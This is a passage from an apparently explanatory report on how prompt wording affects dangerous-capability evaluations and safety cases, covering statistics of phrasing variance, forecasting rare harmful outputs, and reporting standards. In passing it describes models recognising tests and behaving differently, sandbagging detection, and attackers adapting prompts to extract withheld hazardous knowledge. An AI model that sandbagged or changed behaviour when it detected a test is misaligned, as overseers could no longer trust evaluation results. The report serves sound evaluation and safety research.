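The MMLU result depends heavily on Messing's decision to exclude a fifth phrasing he had written. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because phrasings are supposed to share the same answer format. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the wording share from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to measure the effect of paraphrasing, but an evaluator with only one template could be using one like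 the fifth without knowing it.

The share of variance due to wording depends on the design of the test, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean a small effect. In the invented example, wording accounts for 60% of the variance with 100 items and one phrasing, 13% with ten phrasings, and 99% with 10,000 items and one phrasing. The standard deviation between phrasings is 6 points in all three cases. For a safety case, that standard deviation is more useful than the share of variance. In Messing's study, it was below one point on MMLU. Messing notes that paraphrases written by a language model may be more alike than those written by different people, so the estimates could be too low.

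For agents, Messing counts the agent software as part of the prompt, since it sets the system prompt, the tools and the way the agent works through a task. The data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, covered 17 models and six kinds of agent software. Apart from any effect the software had on all models equally, its effect on a given model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The benchmark's published error bars, which reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, clearly separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When the error bars also included variation from the software and the choice of tasks, they separated none of the pairs.

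Messing also found that collecting more data without varying the wording or the judge can make confidence intervals less reliable. On matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one phrasing contained the right value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, less often than with 100. The extra data had narrowed the intervals around a slightly wrong score. Intervals that accounted for variation across judges and phrasings contained the right value at least 95% of the time.

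The best use of a fixed budget varies by benchmark. On MMLU, the best approach was to add questions until none were left and then add phrasings, while running each prompt three times was mostly wasteful. On AILuminate, using three phrasings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the basic test. Using five phrasings and running each eight times raised the cost to 120 times that of the basic test and gained only another 5%.

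Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three phrasings and five runs, or 450 calls to the model. That is enough to show which source of error is largest, but not to set a safety bound, because three phrasings give little information about the spread between phrasings. In one of Messing's checks, a pilot of this kind underestimated the full study's variance by about a quarter.

### Statistical models for a wider set of questions

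The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on a similar problem, with a focus on test items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the test. A safety case almost always needs generalized accuracy, since attackers don't limit themselves to the evaluator's tasks.

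Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars than benchmark accuracy because they must also account for chance in which questions the test contains. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives results for 22 models and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. It adds that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

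Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models. "Mixed" means that the model treats some things as fixed choices, such as which AI system to test, and others as a random sample from a larger pool, such as the questions. "Generalized" means here that it works with the odds of a correct answer, which keeps its predictions between 0% and 100%. In its simplest form, it matches the item response formula used to detect sandbagging, if every question separates strong systems from weak ones equally well:

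log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI system − difficulty of the question

These statistical models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. They can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of evaluated models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the evaluated models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. The 83% average doesn't show this difference, but an evaluator who repeated the questions would see more answers change on the logic task than on the table task.

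According to a comparison by Messing, the NIST framework has no term for wording. But an evaluator can easily draw the same distinction between the score under the tested phrasings and the expected score across all the phrasings people might use. To do this, the evaluator can add a phrasing effect to the right-hand side of the equation and treat the phrasings, like the questions, as a sample.

Working in log-odds also shows why rewording should matter most for tasks of medium difficulty. If a better phrasing adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a 50% success rate rises to 62%, while a 95% success rate rises only to 97%. When Messing analysed the MMLU data on this scale, the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

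### Estimating 100 phrasings on a small budget

Running every item under 100 phrasings would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary test. PromptEval, the method introduced by Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the scores of all the phrasings from a small fraction of the runs. Its simplest version uses the equation above with a value for the quality of each phrasing in place of the system's ability:

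log-odds of a correct answer = quality of the phrasing − difficulty of the item

Suppose a test has 100 templates and 100 items, which makes 10,000 combinations. The evaluator runs 400 of them, chosen so that each template gets four items and each item appears under four templates. Four answers are little evidence about a template on their own, but success on items that most other templates fail suggests that the template is a good one. The method fits a value for every template and every item, uses these values to predict the 9,600 missing results, and estimates each template's score from the observed and predicted results together. The evaluator can then find the median, the 95th percentile or any other quantile of the 100 scores. Better versions also use features of the template's text, so that the results of one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

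Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks for which they had complete results for comparison. On MMLU, they could estimate score quantiles across 100 templates with about as many runs as it takes to evaluate two templates in full. For the median, 200 runs per subject were enough. The extreme quantiles, which matter most for a safety case, needed more.

In the complete results, scores under the best and worst templates differed by around 10 points within a subject for most of the 15 open-weight models. The differences were smaller over the whole benchmark, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. No set of templates worked best for all the models.

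PromptEval can also search for the best template. It runs a few items under each template, drops the weakest templates, and uses the rest of the evaluation budget on the others. In the tests it chose better templates than an earlier method did. As with any search, the chosen template needs a new score on held-out items.

For safety work, PromptEval's main weakness is that its estimates cover only the templates it is given. The MMLU templates differed mainly in formatting, such as dashes and colons, so the 95th percentile shows what a user could gain from good formatting but not from telling the model to plan, check its work or use a tool, as a real expert would. The basic equation also assumes that a good template is good for every item. If one template helps only with cryptography tasks, four answers on other tasks won't reveal that.

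### When every attempt fails

When a model fails every attempt in a test, there is no spread in its scores to measure, but an evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on its success rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of failing all *n* independent attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the failures.

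If a model fails on all of 60 independent phrasings, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of phrasings approximates this bound and gives 5% here.

Suppose the evaluator also made 60 attempts but used only 12 phrasings, five times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the phrasing, the four extra runs of each one add nothing, so the evaluator has only 12 independent results and the bound rises to 22%. Usually the outcome will depend only partly on the phrasing. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same phrasing, the 60 attempts are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%. A report of "60 failures" could therefore support any of these bounds, depending on how the evaluator produced them. Sixty paraphrases that one language model wrote from the same original are probably not 60 independent phrasings either.

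All of these are bounds on the average success rate, so they are less informative about the best phrasing. If one phrasing in 100 works every time, a test of 60 random phrasings will miss it more than half the time.

A low average success rate can also make success likely over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which reaches 64% after 50 attempts. At 4.9%, the upper bound from the 60 failures, an attacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To bring that chance below 5%, the evaluator would need about 2,900 independent failures in a row.

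The 64% figure assumes that attempts are independent, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose 2% of phrasings always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one phrasing and repeats it 50 times has a 2% chance of success, while one who tries 50 different phrasings has a 64% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better. If their chance per attempt rises from 2% to 10% after 25 attempts, their overall chance is 96%.

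Correlation between the evaluator's attempts therefore weakens the evidence that the model is safe. An attacker whose attempts are correlated is less likely to succeed, but the developer can't rely on attackers to keep making similar attempts.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer who can't make thousands of attempts for every danger might try to extrapolate from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for doing this, developed mostly at Anthropic. It is meant to predict whether a model would give a harmful answer to any of, say, 100,000 requests when it gave none in a test of 1,000.

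The method measures the probability that a request produces the harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did. Two requests may both fail in a test even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the output and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. When the target is a specific piece of text, the evaluator can calculate its probability directly from the model. Otherwise, the evaluator has to sample many replies to each request and count how many contain the harmful output.

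Jones and colleagues then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high, then extend the line to make a forecast for a larger number of requests. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate rare floods.

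Each tenfold increase in requests divides the exponent of the best request's probability by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of working (10⁻⁸), and the best of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved, so the forecast for the best of 10,000 requests is 10⁻², or 1%, and for the best of 100,000 it is about 10%, even though no request in the test had more than a one in 10,000 chance of working.

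From such a line, Jones and colleagues forecast three things. One is the highest probability among all the requests, which corresponds to the best phrasing. Another is the share of requests whose probability exceeds some level. The last is the chance of at least one harmful output if users send each request once:

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*)

This is the formula for *k* attempts when each has a different probability of success. The result can approach 100% even if no single attempt is likely to succeed.

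In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones.

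A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a safety decision. Suppose the forecast is 1% and an attacker sends the best request 50 times. The attacker has a 5% chance of success if the true rate is 0.1%, but over 99% if it is 10%. Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten, since the average error was a factor of about 50.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term, a test that is closer to real misuse. They correctly forecast whether at least one request would work more than half the time in 75% of cases. The method also did fairly well at predicting whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable action in a multiple-choice question.

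These experiments mostly measured whether a model would reveal something it had learned to withhold, so the method is more useful for arguments about safeguards than for inability arguments. It could in principle apply to a hacking task, but an evaluator would have to run a long task many times under each phrasing to measure a small probability of success. Newer methods may reduce the number of runs needed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes work on importance sampling, which estimates the chance of a harmful output with fewer samples than plain repetition needs. The paper's own aim is to identify which prompts should get more runs after a few have shown no failures.

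More efficient sampling still relies on the main assumption, that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who send many requests but don't adapt them to the model's replies. An attacker who does adapt is sampling from a different and more dangerous distribution, and a line fitted to the original requests gives no bound for it. Searching directly for harmful prompts addresses this, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find prompts so strange that nobody would send them, and can miss dangerous ones by searching among the wrong prompts.

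## What an evaluation report should say about prompts

If a developer reports only that a model scored 28% on a test of hacking skills, readers can't tell whether the evaluators tried one prompt or a hundred, or whether 28% was the average or the best result. Several organisations have published guidance on evaluation reports since 2025, but little of it covers prompt phrasing in detail.

### What current guidance requires

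NIST is preparing voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and released the first public draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives March 31 as the deadline for comments. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. The draft covers language models and agents, and has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

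*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses how the draft treats prompt wording. NIST recognises prompt sensitivity and mentions sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators change a setting and see how the results change. But it accepts that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, and only warns that the format can still affect the results. For error bars, it names only the model's random choice of words and the choice of items as sources of variation. An evaluator could apparently follow the draft while testing a single phrasing, as long as the report described the settings and qualified its claims.

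The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. In their study of 14 models, with more than 500 benchmark runs, agents often coped well with real faults such as a tool that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction. The researchers ran each task five times. They recommend that evaluators repeat tasks, test rephrased instructions, and report how much performance changes, as well as the average and worst outcomes.

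The Princeton researchers are concerned with reliability, but scores for each phrasing and repeated runs would also help an inability argument. Suppose two models each score 30%, one by failing the same tasks every time and the other by failing different tasks on each run. The researchers point out that the first model is easier to fix. It also better supports an inability argument, because an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request that always fails.

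*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Several criteria concern prompts. Developers should describe their elicitation techniques in sufficient detail, give statistics such as the mean and maximum, state the uncertainty and the number of runs, and report results under alternative testing conditions. If a judge model graded the answers, the report must include an example of the judge's instructions to get full credit.

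None of the 28 criteria covers how many phrasings the evaluators tried or whether the reported uncertainty accounts for differences in wording, so a developer could probably get full marks with one template. This is partly by design, because McCaslin and colleagues wanted to assess the quality of reporting. A report on a poor test can therefore score well if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. They also tried not to demand much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, and testing more phrasings would add to that work.

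The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more with the search for good prompts. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Appendix 3.2 of the code's safety chapter requires companies that sign to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The suggested methods include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and more computation.

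A signatory that tried one careless prompt would therefore probably fall short. But the elicitation requirement doesn't specify how many phrasings to try or how to include wording in the uncertainty. In the introduction to the chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk, though a low score from a single prompt shouldn't count as doing so.

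Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires independent external evaluators, with two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends partly on the two models having comparable benchmark scores. A prompt tuned on the older model could lower a more capable new model's score enough to make the two look similar, so a developer claiming this exemption should report how it chose the prompts for each.

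Two other sets of recommendations leave gaps. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic distinguishes these from tests of specific capabilities, so a good result on a propensity test wouldn't show that a model is unable to do something dangerous. NAAIMES (2026), the international network that recommends splitting tasks into exploratory, tuning and held-out sets, does not cover how to interpret results. For the extra problems of testing agents, it refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST's unfinished draft.

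### What recent reports disclose

Developers usually report their tests of a new model in a system card. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, examined recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little information about why the companies chose the tests they reported, or whether they ran others and left them out. With so little information, readers can't tell whether a whole benchmark was left out, and they have little chance of noticing that a prompt was.

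Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. Anthropic reports that in 43% of transcripts from automated audits, the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised a test and let this affect what it did, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The same criticism applies to a report that describes one prompt and gives no results for any other, because readers can't judge how much the prompt may have affected the score.

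Wang and colleagues disclose more in their report on DRYLAB-Bench, the test of harmful protein design. The report includes the exact changes of wording and the scores with and without refusals, but it omits the spread of scores across the three wordings, which readers most need to judge the effect of phrasing.

An outside evaluator's report should also explain what the evaluator could check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do this well at the start of their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after its feedback. The review concerns misalignment, so it isn't a model for reporting phrasings, but it shares a limitation with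 any review of this kind. People who see only a written report can check its reasoning, but they can't rerun the tests with a different prompt.

### A minimum report

*Declare and Justify* (2024) calls on developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. For prompts, the main assumption is that the tested phrasings are a fair substitute for the ones people will try. Readers can judge this only if they know where the phrasings came from, which others the evaluators tried, and how the scores differed.

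Here is a short report on an invented test of hacking skills, in which the capability threshold is 50%.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model solves fewer than 50% of tasks like these under each tested phrasing |
| Tasks | 100 held-out tasks from a set of 400 |
| Number and origin of phrasings | Eight: the original template (A), three by security specialists working separately (B, C, D), two paraphrases by a language model (E, F) and the two best from a prompt search (G, H) |
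| Equivalence check | Two people who had not seen the scores compared each phrasing with A; they rejected one candidate because it named the vulnerable file |
| Prompts tried and discarded | 56 others from the search, run on tuning tasks only; text and scores in an appendix |
| Repeats | Three runs per task and phrasing, 2,400 in total; repeats of the same prompt differed by about 3 points |
| Score for each phrasing | A 27%, B 22%, C 29%, D 25%, E 24%, F 28%, G 31%, H 38% |
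| Average and range | Average 28%, range 22% to 38% |
| Refusals | 48 runs (2%): nine under H, three under C and six under each of the others |
| Grading | A program checks the flag; a judge model identifies refusals, using instructions given in an appendix; people agreed with it on 97 of 100 transcripts |
| Rule fixed in advance | Count refusals as successes; drop the claim if the 95% upper bound reaches 50% under any phrasing |
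| Upper bounds | 38% for the average, 49% for H |
| Changes to the plan | One: a bug cut off replies under F, so the evaluators fixed it and ran F again |

If the evaluators had used only the original template and counted refusals as failures, they would have reported a score of 25% with an upper bound of about 34%, which looks comfortably below the threshold. The full report shows that the claim holds by only about one point, because of a phrasing the evaluators found by searching.

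The bounds come from the same kind of calculation as in the earlier examples. Counting the three runs of each task as a single result makes them slightly conservative.

The rule for refusals matters a great deal here. If the evaluators had counted them as failures, the upper bound for H would have been 46%. With three more refusals under H, it would have passed 50% and the developer would have had to drop the claim. The best response would then be to repeat the test with a helpful-only model.

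The report should include the discarded prompts. H is the best of 58 prompts from a search, and a reader who saw only eight phrasings might think the evaluators had found it easily. The discarded prompts' scores also help reviewers judge whether the search had stopped producing improvements. Listing these prompts takes little work because the evaluators have already run them.

Scores for individual phrasings also let readers apply a different rule from the developer's, such as one based on the average.

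### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator can preregister a test by recording the plan before seeing the results. Carro and colleagues recommend this for AI evaluations because it has helped in other fields. In medicine, for example, most jurisdictions require researchers to register the methods and analysis of a clinical trial before it starts. Preregistration makes it harder to report only favourable results and tends to reduce false positives.

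In an inability argument, a low score helps the developer. Suppose the developer in the invented example looked at the scores and then decided that H gave the model too much of a hint. Without H, the highest upper bound would fall from 49% to 41%. The developer could also report only the average, or count refusals as failures. People could reasonably argue for any of these choices, so the developer should make them before knowing which ones help its case.

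But elicitation depends on trying things and learning from the results, so evaluators can't register every prompt in advance. The PREP-Eval protocol lets them return to an earlier stage and change the plan, provided they record and justify the change.

It would make sense for evaluators to register their decisions about prompts in two steps. Before searching for phrasings, they would record who will write them, how much effort they will put into the search, how they will check that the phrasings are equivalent, and how they will combine the scores. After tuning, they would record the exact text of the chosen phrasings, and only then run the held-out tasks. An outside party could keep those tasks until the second step is complete, so that the developer couldn't run them early and adjust the plan.

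The plan doesn't have to be public. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose these before or after the test. In their sample report, a developer registers a cut-off of 60% with an outside organisation. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, while a higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would lead to more tests. STREAM also has a criterion for falsification conditions, which are results that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

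### The cost of extra phrasings

The invented test needs 2,400 runs, while a single phrasing with the same number of repeats needs 300. UK AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, the test would cost $24,000 instead of $3,000, not counting the prompt search. This is a small expense for a frontier developer but could be too much for a university group or a small nonprofit.

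Time may be a bigger problem. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually write model reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams working under intense pressure. The writing need not take long, because many of the STREAM criteria can be met in a few sentences and the standard comes with a three-page template. Running and checking thousands of extra attempts is harder to fit in before a release.

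Dividing the tasks among the phrasings would require fewer runs, but for an inability argument it would be better to try many phrasings on the tuning tasks, then run only the most successful ones and the original template in full. The report would have to explain this choice, since the average score for the best few phrasings is a poor guide to the results ordinary users would get.

Developers can also reserve the full procedure for the tests that matter most. Under STREAM, a developer can state that an evaluation isn't central to its safety assessment and then give less explanation of the result. But a developer that later relies on that evaluation to argue that a model is safe should report the phrasings in full.

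### Leaked questions and dangerous prompts

Publishing test items can contaminate the training data of future models, but a report on phrasings mostly needs the text around the items. Evaluators can publish that text as a template without the tasks that go inside it. STREAM requires only one example item with a sample answer, and a developer can redact the sensitive parts.

If a template leaks into training data, a model might recognise the test and behave differently. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the template only after they have stopped using it. In the meantime, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Once the template is released, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the wording hasn't changed.

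Some prompts may be too dangerous to release, because the phrasing that scores highest on a test of hacking or biological weapons is also the one that would help an attacker most. The developer can keep the text of such a prompt private and still publish its score, who wrote it and how reviewers checked it. STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for leaving out hazardous details if an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them and the model report includes a statement from that party.

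Developers already share some evidence in this way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers give specific outside organisations many details of their evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has started to give a team from METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

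When review is confidential, fewer people can find mistakes. A biologist or security researcher who never sees the prompt can't notice that it left out an obvious instruction. The reviewers therefore need enough expertise to notice such mistakes and enough access to try their own phrasings on the model. They should state publicly whether they read the full prompts or only a summary, whether they ran any tests, how their best score compared with the developer's, and whether the developer could veto or redact what they wrote.

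## What a safety case can still claim

In the invented report on hacking skills, the highest upper bound was 49% and the capability threshold was 50%. The developer's claim holds for the eight phrasings it tested, but a ninth phrasing that raised the bound by two points would overturn it. To cover phrasings nobody has tried, a safety case needs a wider gap between the results and the threshold, or a more modest claim.

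### Margins for untested prompts

A developer can act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose experts judge that a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of the tasks in a test, and the developer requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 40%. The 20-point difference is a safety margin. The safety case should state what the margin covers, such as 12 points for better prompts that attackers might find and 8 points for better tools before the next test. If the developer compares the score's upper bound, rather than the score itself, with the 40% limit, the margin doesn't also have to cover statistical error.

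The developer needs some basis for the 12-point allowance. One basis is a comparison of each earlier model's score at release with the best score anyone got from it over the following year. Suppose ten earlier models gained between 2 and 11 points. The allowance would have covered them all, but ten models show little about rare, large jumps. Even if the next model is similar to the others, there is a 1 in 11 chance that it will gain more than any of them did.

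A margin of this size would have been too small for Project Naptime, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on the buffer-overflow tasks in a single attempt, up from 0.05 in the original test. Easier tasks give a better idea of how far a model is from danger. If two models both score 2% on hard hacking tasks, but one solves 90% of beginners' exercises and the other solves 5%, the first is probably much closer to solving the hard tasks. The evaluator should also check that other models can solve the exercises with the same prompt, in case the prompt is causing a low score.

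This assumes that models learn to do the easier tasks first. Barnett and Thiergart criticise a similar assumption in company policies, which rely on a "safety buffer" between early warning signs and dangerous capabilities. They argue that the gap could be smaller than expected, or that both could appear at the same time. They are writing about predicting future models, but their concern also applies to a developer who infers that a model can't do harder tasks because it fails easy ones.

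### Answering "another phrasing would succeed"

The cyber safety case template records possible objections as defeaters. "Another phrasing would succeed" should be one of them, attached to the claim that the evaluators brought out the model's abilities. Different versions of this objection call for different evidence.

| Objection | Evidence against it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the prompt | Transcripts show it working towards the right goal and failing at the task itself | A hint might have led it to a better approach |
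| The evaluators didn't search enough | Outside experts tried their own prompts and found nothing better | Attackers may have more time |
| The model has an ability that prompts don't bring out | Fine-tuning on correct solutions barely raises the score | The solutions may not suit the model |
| Someone will invent a better method | The margin is larger than past improvements | The next improvement may be unusually large |

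No test at release can fully answer the last objection, so the safety case should list events that would reopen it. These might include a new prompting technique, a large fall in the cost of long runs, or a report that a user got a much better result. The developer could then try the new method on a small set of tasks and repeat the full test if the score rises by, say, more than half the allowance for better prompts.

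Reassessment is useful only if the developer still controls the model. If people can download it, the margin has to cover every improvement for as long as they use their copies.

### How much confidence the argument deserves

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to quantify confidence in the cyber template using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. The analysis starts from the template's claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests on separate claims about conventional and novel attacks.

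Barrett and colleagues express confidence in such claims as a probability and compare it to confidence in a weather forecast. If it is sunny 19 out of the 20 times a forecaster predicts sun, people can be 95% confident in the next forecast of sun.

They calculated confidence for a small part of the template with seven components, all of which have to hold. One method multiplies the confidence in each component. The other adds up the doubts, so that seven doubts of 1% give a total doubt of 7%:

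product: *c₁* × *c₂* × … × *c₇*

sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − *c₁*) + (1 − *c₂*) + … + (1 − *c₇*)]

With either method, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each component.

Doubt about wording would mainly weaken the claim that the evaluators brought out the model's abilities. It would also weaken the claims that the tasks represent real attacks and that the threshold score is set at the right level. Suppose one of the seven components is the claim that no realistic phrasing would take the score above the threshold, and the developer is 90% confident in it. If the developer is 99.3% confident in each of the other six, overall confidence is 86%, compared with 95% if all seven were at 99.3%. Certainty about the other six would raise it only to 90%.

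Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach 99.3% for claims about uncertain future outcomes, which would include claims about the prompts people will discover after release. A full safety case also has many more than seven components. But they point out that the result depends on the structure of the argument, and that several arguments for the same claim might improve it. A prompt search and a fine-tuning experiment could support the same claim in this way, provided they don't share a weakness such as an awkward answer format.

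Another option is to make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that harm above a stated size has at most a certain probability. Likewise, a developer could replace "no prompt will make the model succeed" with "a novice with $1,000 and three weeks has at most a 5% chance of success". Experiments with people could support the second claim, but no experiment could try every prompt, as the first would require. Decision-makers would also see how much risk they were accepting.

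To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues suggest a variation on the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, with language models in place of the experts. They argue that this is easier to reproduce and potentially more transparent than asking people. But the models' estimates may also depend on the question's phrasing, so it would be sensible to ask in several ways and report the spread of estimates.

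Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce credible numbers, although trying to do so could improve a safety case by exposing its weak points. They suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. The wording objection should usually come early, because it has often proved right and trying a few very different prompts takes little work.

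### The dispute over upper bounds

Some critics think that no amount of this work can show what a model is unable to do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. They say that when a model fails a test, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they used the best possible methods. The model might succeed with more training, better agent software or a new way of interacting with it.

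Models can learn from information in the prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every step of an attack might manage them all after reading worked examples, so a test without those examples could underestimate it. Fine-tuning is also limited, because evaluators can't write training examples of an attack no human has thought of.

The best defence of inability arguments is that a safety case doesn't need an absolute upper bound on capability. An engineer who approves a bridge only has to show that it will carry the traffic allowed on it. Similarly, the cyber template concerns attackers with limited money, time and skill. Evaluators can have more of all three, and they can also train the model and turn off its refusals. If the model still fails easy tasks by a wide margin, a novice is unlikely to do much better with it. The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems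 with low enough capabilities.

On misuse, the two sides disagree mostly about whether evaluators do better than attackers at bringing out a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can bring out, and they write that evaluators who outperform attackers could in principle assess the risk of misuse. But they think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important kinds of attack or underestimate what the model can do.

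What a safety case can still claim depends partly on how predictable the gains from better elicitation are. If most new methods add a few points, a developer can measure past gains and set a margin. If a new method occasionally multiplies one model's score while barely affecting others, past gains are a poor guide. Evidence supports both patterns. Careful paraphrases usually change a strong model's score by a few points at most, and in UK AISI's cyber tests each doubling of the token budget added a roughly constant amount. But one added sentence almost tripled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in Project Naptime. A margin can probably cover ordinary rewording, but not a prompt that tells the model something important that the evaluators left out.

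Developers may also underestimate attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, question the assumption that people need hands-on experience to make biological weapons. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If novices can do more than a safety case assumes, a little help from a model may be enough to make them dangerous.

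Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest for AI systems that act on their own. An autonomous system might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out, so the limits of human attackers do not bound what it could do. A defender of inability arguments would need other evidence for such systems, such as results from training the model directly on the task.

### The costs of the two errors

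A developer that relies on a misleadingly low score may release a dangerous model. One that relies on an inflated score may restrict a harmless model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and *R* the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost if:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

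If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict the model whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%.

Prompt quality can then decide the outcome. Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous, and the model then fails the capability test. A harmless model would always fail, but so would some dangerous ones if the prompt is poor.

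| Dangerous models that would fail this test | Chance that this model is dangerous | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | Restrict |
| 10% | 2.4% | Restrict |
| 5% | 1.2% | Release |

The model's score is the same in all three rows, but only the last test is thorough enough to justify release. The numbers are invented, and in practice people would disagree about all of them, especially how harmful a catastrophe would be. The calculation still shows why a developer needs much stronger evidence when the possible harm is severe.

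If a harmless model is restricted, its refusals can obstruct biologists and people who defend computer networks, and its developer may waste money and time on safeguards. Repeated false alarms could also lead staff to take later alarms less seriously. An evaluator who suspects that memorised answers or an overly helpful hint inflated a high score should therefore check it as carefully as a low one.

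Restrictions are usually easier to reverse than a release. If a high score is in doubt, a developer can apply safeguards while evaluators repeat the test with new items, then remove the safeguards if the score was a mistake.

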